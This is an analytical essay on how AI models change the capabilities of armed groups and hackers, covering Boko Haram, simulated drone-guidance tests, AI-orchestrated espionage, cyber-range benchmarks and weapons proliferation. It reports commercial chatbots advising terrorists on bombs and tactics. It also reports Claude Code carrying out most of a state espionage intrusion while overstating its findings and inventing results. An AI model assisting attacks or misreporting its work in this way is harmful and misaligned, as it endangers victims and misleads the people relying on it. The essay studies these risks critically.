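Evidence independent of AI companies comes from north-eastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the jihadist movement Boko Haram for almost a decade, interviewed 27 of its former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the group had been using the major commercial AI models since 2023. Members asked the models how to operate captured weapons, how to make bombs more destructive, what tactics to try and why attacks had failed. The former members also said AI played an important role in teaching them to arm drones.

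Both of the movement's rival factions set up special units to use AI tools. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They passed questions up to a commander or to the AI unit, whose members consulted the models and sent back advice. Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, had come to the camps to train selected commanders, and one session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and helped with accounts and later problems.

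According to the Greek Dnews article *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, these units consisted of people with specialist knowledge, including engineers, weapons experts and bomb-makers. A former commander described one unit of 23 people in a solar-powered workplace. Boko Haram still relied on its technical specialists when it used AI. It put some of them in charge of the AI, which took them away from other work or at least gave them a second job.

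The group, which was short of experts, probably did this so that a few experts could serve many more commanders. A bomb-maker with a chatbot can also answer questions about a captured vehicle or a failed raid. HSToday adds that a unit with its own equipment and accounts is more durable than any one member's knowledge. An armed group that regularly loses people to fighting and desertion may value that durability more than a smaller payroll. The foreign trainers' role also suggests that people learn to use AI from one another, much as they learned earlier weapons skills.

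One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60 of them, and that it learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. If this is accurate, AI did reduce the number of people needed, but those people were infantry. A competent officer or a military manual could have given similar advice, including on how to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles, another use that Juelich describes. AI was valuable to Boko Haram partly because its commanders had so little other professional advice, so it could help them a lot even though the information was ordinary.

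The study rests mainly on 57 interviews with 27 people, according to Mohammed (2026) in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. It therefore records what they remember and believe, and a fighter who sees a bigger explosion after consulting a chatbot may give the chatbot too much credit. HSToday says that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled any otherwise impossible attack. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who, according to ADF Magazine, were last involved with the movement in 2024, so much of their experience must have been with models far weaker than today's.

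Other terrorism researchers read the findings cautiously. Graig Klein of Leiden University, who has independently studied jihadists' use of AI, told Modern Ghana for its article *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI was mostly a "force multiplier" and less likely to produce new kinds of attack or new weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

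Juelich accepts that these cases have not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks, but argues that small gains can add up to new capabilities, as they seem to have done with drones. She also cites a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Armed groups can evidently still get answers from newer models. But the Amazon trial showed that a plan can look expert without providing much real uplift, so the GAO finding is better evidence that groups can get such plans than that they could carry them out.

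Juelich suggests a motive that might also explain the Yemen case. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told her, and "AI gives you accuracy." Graig Klein similarly says that AI allows trial and error without necessarily having to try. This may often be true for tactics, but the Yemeni rocket makers still had to launch a rocket to find out whether it would fly.

### Drones in a simulator

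Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of its models, tried to measure the engineering ability directly. The team gave each model a written brief, basic programming tools and a small simulated drone. The simulation included wind and imperfect sensors. The model wrote flight software, launched the drone and received roughly what an engineer gets from a test flight, including the result, the flight path and pictures from the drone's camera. It could then change the code and fly again until it reached its limit, which was 12 launches in most tests.

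In the guidance test, the drone began in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle on a road. The simulator marked the vehicle in the first camera image, and the software had to follow the vehicle and fly the drone into it within 90 seconds. Some drones in Ukraine already work in a similar way, with an operator choosing the target and software flying the last few hundred metres. Anthropic tested each model at nine settings of varying difficulty, with five separate attempts per setting and 12 launches per attempt, for a total of 540 launches per model.

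A second test required software to drop a load close to a target. The table shows the share of flights in which the typical miss was five metres or less, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Guidance: parked, conspicuous car | Guidance: car at road speed | Guidance: all nine settings | Load drop: still target | Load drop: slowly moving target |
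|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | Nearly all | 76% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 92% | 77% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | Nearly all | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 83% | 53% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 92% | Few |

The 80 and 20 per cent figures do not estimate how often a real weapon would hit. The overall figure for Opus 5 is low because Anthropic included settings it expected to be very hard. No model could consistently hit the vehicle when it was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape. When the vehicle only had dull colours, Opus 5 hit it in 8 per cent of launches and no other model hit it at all. Nearly half of Opus 5's 108 or so hits came in the easiest setting. Nearly all of Kimi K3's hits did too, since 15 per cent of the 60 launches in that setting is nine hits and 1.6 per cent of the 540 launches overall is also about nine.

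In another respect the scores are too low, because they count every launch, including the early ones in which the model was still finding its mistakes. An engineer would use only the last version, which should usually be better than the average. Anthropic chose this scoring to reward models that reach a working solution quickly, which is sensible if launches are expensive.

The differences between models also look more precise than they are. Each percentage for a single setting comes from only five attempts. Once a model has written a good program, the rest of its launches in that attempt will tend to succeed, so 60 launches provide much less information than 60 independent tests would. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview in the easiest setting could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Kimi K3 is probably real.

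A model's general strength did not fully determine its results. Opus 5 beat both Mythos models in the guidance test, which Anthropic attributes to working habits. Opus 5 changed about 9 per cent of its code between launches, compared with about 25 per cent for Mythos Preview. It was also the only model that tested its code in a small simulation of its own before using a launch. A manager would look for these habits in a human test engineer, and a group with few rockets would need them.

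The remaining test measured navigation to a destination when satellite signals are unreliable. After 12 practice flights, each model's software made five new scored flights. With accurate satellite signals, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route and usually stopped within a metre or two of the end. When the signal disappeared, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights to within five metres, while Kimi K3 ended well over 100 metres away. False signals were harder still, and no model succeeded in the most difficult setting. Gusts of wind also made the load-dropping test harder. In its hardest setting, Opus 5 reached 28 per cent and no other model exceeded 7 per cent.

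The best models could write working software for simple versions of every task, but they mostly failed when an opponent hid, moved or interfered. They might therefore have been more useful to a group that wanted to hit a parked vehicle or a building, which is similar to the easy settings. A military that expected camouflage and jamming would have faced the hard settings and still needed good engineers.

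Anthropic argues that its results are "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet access, no finished software to build on and no person reading the flight records, and a human partner might have caught many of the weaker models' errors. The argument seems right for people like the Yemeni engineers, who know how a vehicle should behave. It is less obviously right for beginners, who often made the models' answers worse in the biology experiment by Zhang, Knight and colleagues.

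The simulator also left out much of what makes the real work hard. It did not include hardware faults such as bad soldering or damage in transport. Its pictures were far simpler than those from a real camera, although Anthropic notes that this also made the task harder in some ways, because a dull vehicle is easier to hide in a simple scene and real drones can carry better cameras. Anthropic accepts that nothing substitutes for testing in hardware, but defends the tests as a way to track how models improve and argues that progress in the simulator should translate into progress outside it. However, the published results compare several models in use in 2026 and do not show a trend over time. The main evidence for a trend is a statement by Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who told Reuters, as Gulf News reports, that models a year earlier would not have been as good at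 improving drone or missile software.

The tests do not measure how much the models help human engineers, because Anthropic did not have engineers attempt the same tasks with or without a model. It also did not compare its models' code with software that people can already download or buy. Some drones in use carry a separate module that tracks the target, the part of the guidance task that the models most often failed in the harder settings. An AI that can almost write tracking software adds little for a group that can buy such a module.

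A modest experiment could fill part of this gap. Engineers who know small drones but not guidance software could attempt the same simulated tasks, some with an AI agent and some with only a search engine and open-source code. A government laboratory could run it without launching anything, and the participants would resemble the people in Anthropic's cases. So far, the simulated tests show that models can do a specialist's work in easy conditions, and there are recorded cases of people with hardware who want to use them for that work.

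The simulation allows 12 launches, and this is the part that applies least evenly to real weapons. Simulated launches use up no hardware, and a group flying small commercial drones could make 12 attempts and perhaps break a few aircraft. For a large rocket, 12 launches would be a substantial test programme, and Anthropic describes only one launch by the cell in Yemen. An AI programmer that needs several tries to get its code right should therefore help makers of cheap drones sooner than it helps makers of ballistic missiles.

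## Hacking operations, where labour is most of the cost

Hackers can make even more failed attempts than the makers of small drones, because they can test a program hundreds of times on a copy of the target's software and don't have to manufacture the result. A hacking unit needs little equipment beyond computers, rented servers and an internet connection, so it spends most of its money on skilled people. Hacking is therefore the clearest test of whether AI can do enough of the skilled work to matter, because if AI could not shrink a hacking team, it would be unlikely to shrink one that also has to build rockets.

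*Commercial offensive cyber capabilities*, a study by the British government's technology department (DSIT), found that firms that break into their clients' networks to test them relied on manual work by specialists. The people interviewed thought that attackers were then using AI mostly to write more convincing deceptive messages.

### How an espionage operation divides its work

In a large state operation, officials decide whose secrets they want. Researchers look for flaws in the software the targets use, and programmers write tools to exploit them. Other staff rent and maintain the servers. Operators enter a network, work out its layout and find the data, which analysts and translators then read. Managers decide which risks are worth taking.

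According to Anthropic, hacking operations used to be limited by a shortage of working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and a shortage of operators skilled enough to use them. A government with enough money can buy exploits, but the operators' work grows with the number of targets, because they have to learn their way around each network they enter. AI should save the most labour here, because an AI agent can be copied for each network.

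### The campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools, most of them freely available, and ran many copies of it at once.

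Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a way in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for 2 to 6 hours, and the person needed 5 to 20 minutes.

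If people did 10 to 20 per cent of the work and Claude's share required no labour, Amdahl's law gives a five- to tenfold reduction in labour. A campaign that once occupied 50 people would need five to ten. The real saving was probably smaller, because somebody had to build the system that divided the work among the agents, and Claude may have done searches that a human team would have skipped because they weren't worth the time. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part.

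Checking Claude's work also took time, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The problem is milder than the one facing the rocket makers in Yemen, because an operator can test a password in seconds, although a failed login can alert the defenders.

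The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams once it had the information it wanted. So the AI probably replaced operators inside a large organisation that still had people to use the stolen information.

### What the critics said, and what happened next

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report, and The Stack, a technology news site, collected their objections a few days later. The most serious was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the server addresses and file fingerprints that let defenders look for the same intruders in their own networks. A specialist who writes as djnn complained that hardly anything in the report could be verified. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The Grugq, a security researcher, asked why Chinese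 hackers needed an American model if China was doing so well in AI.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In answer to the Grugq's question, a group that wanted the best agent available had a reason to use an American one, even at the risk of being watched.

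Anthropic has partly met the demand for evidence, though not for this campaign. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several newer cases. For one of them, it names the malware and links the case to a Russian group that other investigators had already described. Microsoft had separately described one of that group's methods in July. Some independent evidence also came before Anthropic's 2025 report. The Stack notes that in October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that another group, believed to be linked to China, was using language models, partly because some of the group's decisions made no sense.

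The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody outside the company has checked it. But later tests by other organisations have largely removed the broader doubt about whether a model could do this kind of work at all.

### Skill and orchestration in 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat posed by the user, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

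The user's technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score (the correlation was 0.28), accounting for only about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of different techniques was almost as poor a guide. The Chinese campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. According to the paper, dangerous users now differ from the rest in orchestration, meaning how well they arrange for agents to carry out the stages of an attack one after another.

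That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. It rests largely on the one Chinese case, because the standard catalogue of hacking techniques they used has no entry for orchestration, so they could not count it across the 832 accounts. They could count the kinds of work people requested. Sixty-nine per cent of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, before an attack. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move through a network they had already entered, and those had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

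The rise in risk is also uncertain. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The score measures how worrying an account looked, not whether its attacks worked.

Orchestration is itself a skill, but people can package it as software. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on regulating hacking tools, argues that states and organised criminals never lacked such software, and that it becomes a commodity once somebody publishes it. Anthropic has since found several groups using published frameworks of this kind.

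### States, criminals and one hacktivist

Anthropic's September 2026 report makes the stronger claim that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Its best example is a single French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics in the spring of 2026 and broke into at least 14. The activist worked for a month using stolen access to AI models. Working alone, the activist also built a search engine containing tens of millions of rows of leaked data to expose people associated with a political movement.

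A Chinese-speaking group, with two computing undergraduates among its members, targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company. The Russian spies' AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products began to detect it, and people stepped in mainly to refine the process.

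These cases support the claim about labour better than the claim about skill. One of the Chinese students had already interned at a security company, and Anthropic does not establish what the French activist could have done without AI. These hackers resemble the engineers in Yemen, who had part of the necessary expertise and used AI for much of the rest.

Anthropic's claim that intent, more than sophistication, now distinguishes states from smaller groups seems too strong. A state has analysts who can use what it steals, and it can protect its hackers from arrest. One of the criminals left servers and passwords exposed, a mistake that a professional service would try hard to avoid. Anthropic also says that people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions, so more autonomous attacks were not always more harmful.

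### From chatbots to agents

RAND ran the trial that best separates beginners from trained people (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). It gave 157 people three practice attacks to complete, and half of the participants had AI chatbots. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI. The chatbots refused requests from half of the people who had them.

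The trial ended in January 2026, and its result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models available that April. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions, and otherwise only dealt with processes that got stuck.

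Novices with chatbots tend to fail at understanding the instructions or carrying them out. The agent did the work itself, so a novice using one would not have to do either. Its results are the clearest evidence so far that AI can let untrained people do skilled work, and not just speed up those who already can. However, the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting novices, and nobody was defending the systems.

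By contrast, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI helped experienced teams considerably in a large contest, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. The contest included 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. Teams entered either with AI or without it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the figures come from the company that ran the contest. Still, expertise may continue to matter on problems that an agent cannot finish alone.

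### Measuring the agents against professionals

Researchers often measure this ability by a *time horizon*, the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) describes an early estimate of six minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, which relied heavily on AI guesses of how long people would take. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, then had ten professional hackers help set the times for a new study. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 452* that the best models of early 2026 had a horizon of 3.2 hours, and that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

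Those models had a limited computing budget. When the budget was five times as large, one model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A group with money but few experts can therefore make up for some of its missing expertise by paying for more computing.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter standard, 80 per cent success. By February 2026 AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so well on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure them properly. Only six of the test's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

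AISI also builds simulated company networks, in which an agent has to complete a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the joint British and American assessment that produced the results for Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for Zero Energy, the newest network.

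| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is weakly defended, and its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. The agents had to do their own research and build or repair their own tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve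 it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 to solve it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a configuration error let the agents reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The models might do better with an expert guiding them.

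Cheap attempts are worth less against a real target, because failures in a live network might well alert someone. A model that succeeded one time in ten at $85 an attempt, roughly what AISI paid for a full run with two older Claude models, would cost $850 per success. That is little for 20 hours of expert work, but each success would come with an average of nine failures.

### Whether defenders gain as much

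Defenders can use the same models. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. Defenders design the network, can monitor it and outnumber the attackers. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need to succeed only once. AI agents make the choice of target more valuable because trying another one takes so little work. One criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with much the same method.

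The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from the search for software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the serious flaws published by 21 organisations, including companies with early access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above that level in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the newest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

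Epoch AI doubts that Mythos Preview's abilities alone explain the results, since Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI found a clearer advance in writing exploits, where it estimates that the model is about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Working exploits also help defenders, because they prove that a flaw is real and so reduce the time people waste on false alarms.

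Once a flaw is found, however, programmers still have to write and test a correction, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, but many don't have the staff to do that. Attackers have no such backlog and can pick the organisations that are slowest to install corrections.

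Defenders with early access to closed models get a head start. AISI found that by mid-2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, a smaller gap than the year before. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported the first success by a closed model, although much less reliably.

The gains are therefore unlikely to be equal. A large software company with good engineers may gain at least as much as its attackers, while a small hospital with old computers probably gains less. Nobody has yet published a test in which skilled defenders with AI face attackers with AI, so it is unknown which side gains more overall. Better defences also hinder some attackers more than others. A lone hacker can still look for a neglected network, but a spy who needs the secrets of one well-defended ministry may still need experts at staying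 hidden.

### Projects with physical parts

Hacking supports the premise that AI can do most of a skilled job, but under unusually good conditions. Mistakes have minor consequences, a computer can often check the answer, and the agent can do the work itself. In a missile programme, only the software and some of the analysis meet those conditions. The Chinese campaign implies a saving of up to 5 or 10 times, while the saving in the hypothetical missile project could not exceed 2.5 times. The gains RAND found with agents may not carry over to laboratory work either, because without suitable robots the novice still has to do the task.

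Hacking can nevertheless help a weapons programme directly. The Russian group in Anthropic's report stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days analysing it, recovering the design, the parts list and the suppliers' names. Stolen software can run as it is, whereas Soviet engineers had little use for stolen plans because their machine tools could not make the propellers. A programme that steals software may need fewer programmers, though it still has to obtain the parts.

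## Materials, testing and production: what AI does not supply

A programme that writes its software with AI, or steals it, still needs hardware for the software to steer. The third premise is that the organisation can also get the materials, parts, money, and places to test and build, and can keep the work secret long enough to finish before somebody stops it.

The scarcest input limits the output. If N is the number of weapons a group can finish in a year, then

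N = min(engineering, materials, parts, tests, production)

where each term is the number of weapons that one input would allow if everything else were plentiful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's engineers can prepare 10 guided rockets a year, that it can get motors for 30, and that its workshop can assemble 50. It finishes 10. If AI lets the same engineers prepare 100, the group finishes 30. A tenfold gain in engineering has become a threefold gain in rockets, and the supply of motors now sets the pace. A group that could only ever get 10 motors would have gained nothing.

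The table gives a rough judgement of how AI affects each input, as long as robots can't do most of the physical work.

| Input | Effect of AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled materials | Little change, so more decisive | A model can help people run a plant but can't stand in for one |
| Precision parts | Somewhat easier to get | Finding sellers and placing orders is office work |
| Tests | Somewhat fewer needed | Simulation catches some faults before a launch |
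| Production | Little change, so more decisive | People and machines still have to make every weapon |
| Money | Slightly less needed | AI cuts the wage bill but not the price of equipment |
| Secrecy | Mixed | Fewer people know, but an AI company may see the work |

### Nuclear weapons

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year of interviews and surveys that asked specialists how AI might affect each stage of making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The study was done for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, with funding from a Pentagon agency. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions, most of them from the United States and allied countries. The overall verdict was that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser".

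For nuclear weapons, the specialists expected AI to help with calculations, the design and manufacture of non-nuclear parts, and guiding the missile that carries the warhead. They saw no way for AI to remove the need for fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that makes the explosion possible. People would still have to build an enrichment plant, though AI might help engineers find faults in it or run it more efficiently.

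Iraq struggled to enrich uranium partly because it lacked people who could run the process, so a model that was good at diagnosing faults would have relieved some of its shortage of material as well as its shortage of skilled people. The respondents doubted that AI could diagnose faults well, because the process is complex and useful data about it are scarce.

For biological and chemical weapons, they expected AI to help mostly in early research, and much less in handling, production and turning an agent into a weapon. People with some of the training, such as biologists who had never worked on weapons, would gain most.

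The respondents gave these opinions in 2025 or earlier. Their worries about models inventing facts are probably somewhat less warranted now, but their point about fissile material still holds, because a model can't supply uranium however good its answers are.

The plants also make a programme easier to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that producing fissile material leaves detectable traces or requires large sites, whereas a small laboratory is enough to turn the material into a weapon. AI therefore helps most with work that inspectors have always found hard to detect.

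Allison and Herzog are nevertheless more worried than Bajema and Zarka. They model a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, such as AI and 3D printing, and technologies that help others detect it, such as satellites and the analysis of trade records. Each side gets a score, and the gap between the scores is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P, the score of the enabling technologies in year t, starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. D, the score of the detection technologies, starts at 50 and rises in two steps to 59. Monitors find almost every secret programme while the index is well below zero, but only one in ten once it is well above zero.

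The table shows the results for three speeds of progress. The last three columns give the chance that at least one state starts a secret weapons programme within ten years and escapes detection.

| Scenario | Enabling score doubles in | It overtakes detection after | Chance of an undetected programme | With large, early detection upgrades | If weak detection tempts more states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
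| Limited AI | 3 years | About 6 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | About 2 years | About 4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | About 1 year | 33% | 32% | 76% |

Most of these figures follow from a few assumptions and can nearly be reproduced by hand. Allison and Herzog give each of ten capable states a 0.5 per cent chance of a secret attempt each year, which makes 0.05 attempts a year worldwide. Once the enabling technologies are clearly ahead, 90 per cent of attempts escape detection, so each year of that lead adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 expected undetected programmes. In the fastest scenario the lead lasts about nine years, which gives 0.40 expected programmes and a 1 − e^(−0.40) = 33 per cent chance of at least one. In this version of the model, AI affects the result only by determining when the lead begins.

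The seven-month doubling time is the most doubtful input. It comes from the pace at which AI models have improved at some tasks, but Allison and Herzog apply it to a state's ability to hide a weapons programme. Using AI to help design an enrichment plant does not make the plant harder to photograph by satellite.

The ceiling matters just as much. It is supposed to represent the limits set by materials and physics, but at 120 it is six times today's score and about twice the level that detection reaches without the upgrades. With a ceiling of 40, still double today's score, the enabling technologies would never catch up with detection, and the chance of an undetected programme would stay below 1 per cent however fast AI improved. The model therefore can't show whether fissile material will continue to limit proliferation, because the answer depends largely on the ceiling assumed.

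The 76 per cent figure needs a further assumption, that secret attempts become up to four times as common once states see that detection has fallen far behind. Allison and Herzog say that they chose these values for plausibility and had no precedent for them. They also describe the whole model as a way to structure thinking and not as a forecast. (One of their sensitivity results looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their own formula it would cut the risk by about 6 per cent.)

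The model is more useful for comparing policies. The large detection upgrades remove nearly all the risk if AI progresses slowly, but in the fastest scenario detection still falls behind, only about four months later than it would without them. If AI progresses anything like that fast, governments would have to control the enabling technologies or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb, as well as improve sensors.

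### Missiles and the Houthis' suppliers

A missile programme needs motors, precise parts and live tests, but no fissile material. The Houthis in Yemen are a well-documented example. When they took the capital in 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. They have since fired ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* draws on about 150 interviews and a database of almost 140 seized shipments to explain how this happened. In the early years of the war, Iran sent mostly finished weapons. From about 2018 it increasingly sent components, and in 2024 and 2025 more than 80 per cent of the items authorities seized were for manufacturing weapons. The Houthis now make missile bodies, rocket fuel and explosives, but they still depend on Iran for designs, guidance systems, and critical parts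 such as fins and motors. Houthi personnel have also gone to Iran and Lebanon for training.

Seizures are an imperfect guide because they show only what the patrols happened to catch, and outsiders may know least about the most important parts. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but the patrols have captured only five motors for such missiles, all in one shipment.

Iran also does some of the engineering before a shipment leaves. The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026) describes a study of more than 800 seized components by Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons. Only 5 per cent of the components came from Iran, and the rest from 16 other countries and territories. But the missile parts arrived as kits under Iranian missile names, with codes showing which component belonged to which system, so the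 Houthis didn't have to work out which parts fit together.

AI could plausibly replace some of the design work and guidance software on the list of Iranian supplies. It can't replace the motors, or the sensors that steer a missile to its target. A single shipment seized in June 2025 contained more than fifty of these sensors.

The Houthis have started to find some of the hardware elsewhere. According to The National's *Houthis make ‘major leap’ building advanced missiles with greater Middle East range* (2026), Conflict Armament Research examined custom-made parts from a Chinese metalworking company, including airframe and motor pieces for the Kheibar Shekan, an advanced Iranian ballistic missile. The Houthis seem to have bought the parts without using Iran's networks.

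It is less clear that the Houthis can turn these parts into missiles. Fabian Hinz of Conflict Armament Research says in *The Houthis are building an advanced missile with Chinese parts*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Mint, that such imports could mean the Houthis are already manufacturing or are trying and failing. Nawaf Obaid of King's College London told The National that the Houthis can't yet build missiles in significant numbers, that their main constraint is time, and that Iranian experts in Yemen are speeding up the work.

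The number of missiles matters because Saudi defences intercept 85 to 90 per cent of them, according to an estimate by Obaid's department. At that rate, the Houthis have to fire about seven to ten missiles for each one that gets through. Better guidance software might improve those odds, but the workshops still have to produce every missile. Obaid also attributes the October strike on Riyadh's airport to a gap between layers of the air defences rather than a technological breakthrough, which is another reason to doubt the reports linking the strike to Claude.

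Mohammed al-Basha, a risk consultant in Washington, told the Wall Street Journal that the Houthis have used AI for drone and missile software, though the article gives no details. But AI can't explain most of their progress, which came from a patron's support, a decade of war and extensive smuggling. They were receiving parts for at least ten types of missile by June 2025, and the activity in northern Yemen that Anthropic reported began no earlier than December 2025.

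### Small drones and Ukraine

Makers of small drones can buy most of what they need. Business Today's *How Chinese parts are helping Houthis build weapons inside Yemen* reports that ordinary online marketplaces sell engines, batteries and flight controllers. Small drones are therefore the project most likely to have a shortage of engineers as the only remaining obstacle.

Ukraine shows how quickly such an industry can grow. It had roughly 10 drone manufacturers before the Russian invasion of 2022 and now has several hundred, according to a column by Steven Boykey Sidley in Daily Maverick, a South African news site. They made an estimated 4.5 million drones in 2025.

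Cheap components, volunteers, crowdfunding and government money account for much of this. Brave1, a state programme that began in April 2023, has awarded more than 500 grants and tries to get prototypes to the front within weeks. Ukraine also had many technically skilled people who had never worked on weapons. One founder had run a pet-camera company and reused what he knew about recognising movement and sending video over bad connections. Another was a television producer who fixed a mine to an agricultural drone. The war gave such people a reason to change jobs, and soldiers soon told them whether their products worked.

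No figures isolate AI's contribution, but it was probably small at first, because the industry was already growing fast in 2023, when chatbots could write short pieces of code but could not take over much of an engineering project. Sidley gives examples of AI inside the drones, such as software that flies the last stretch to a target. This kind of AI improves the weapon but adds to engineers' work, because they have to develop it.

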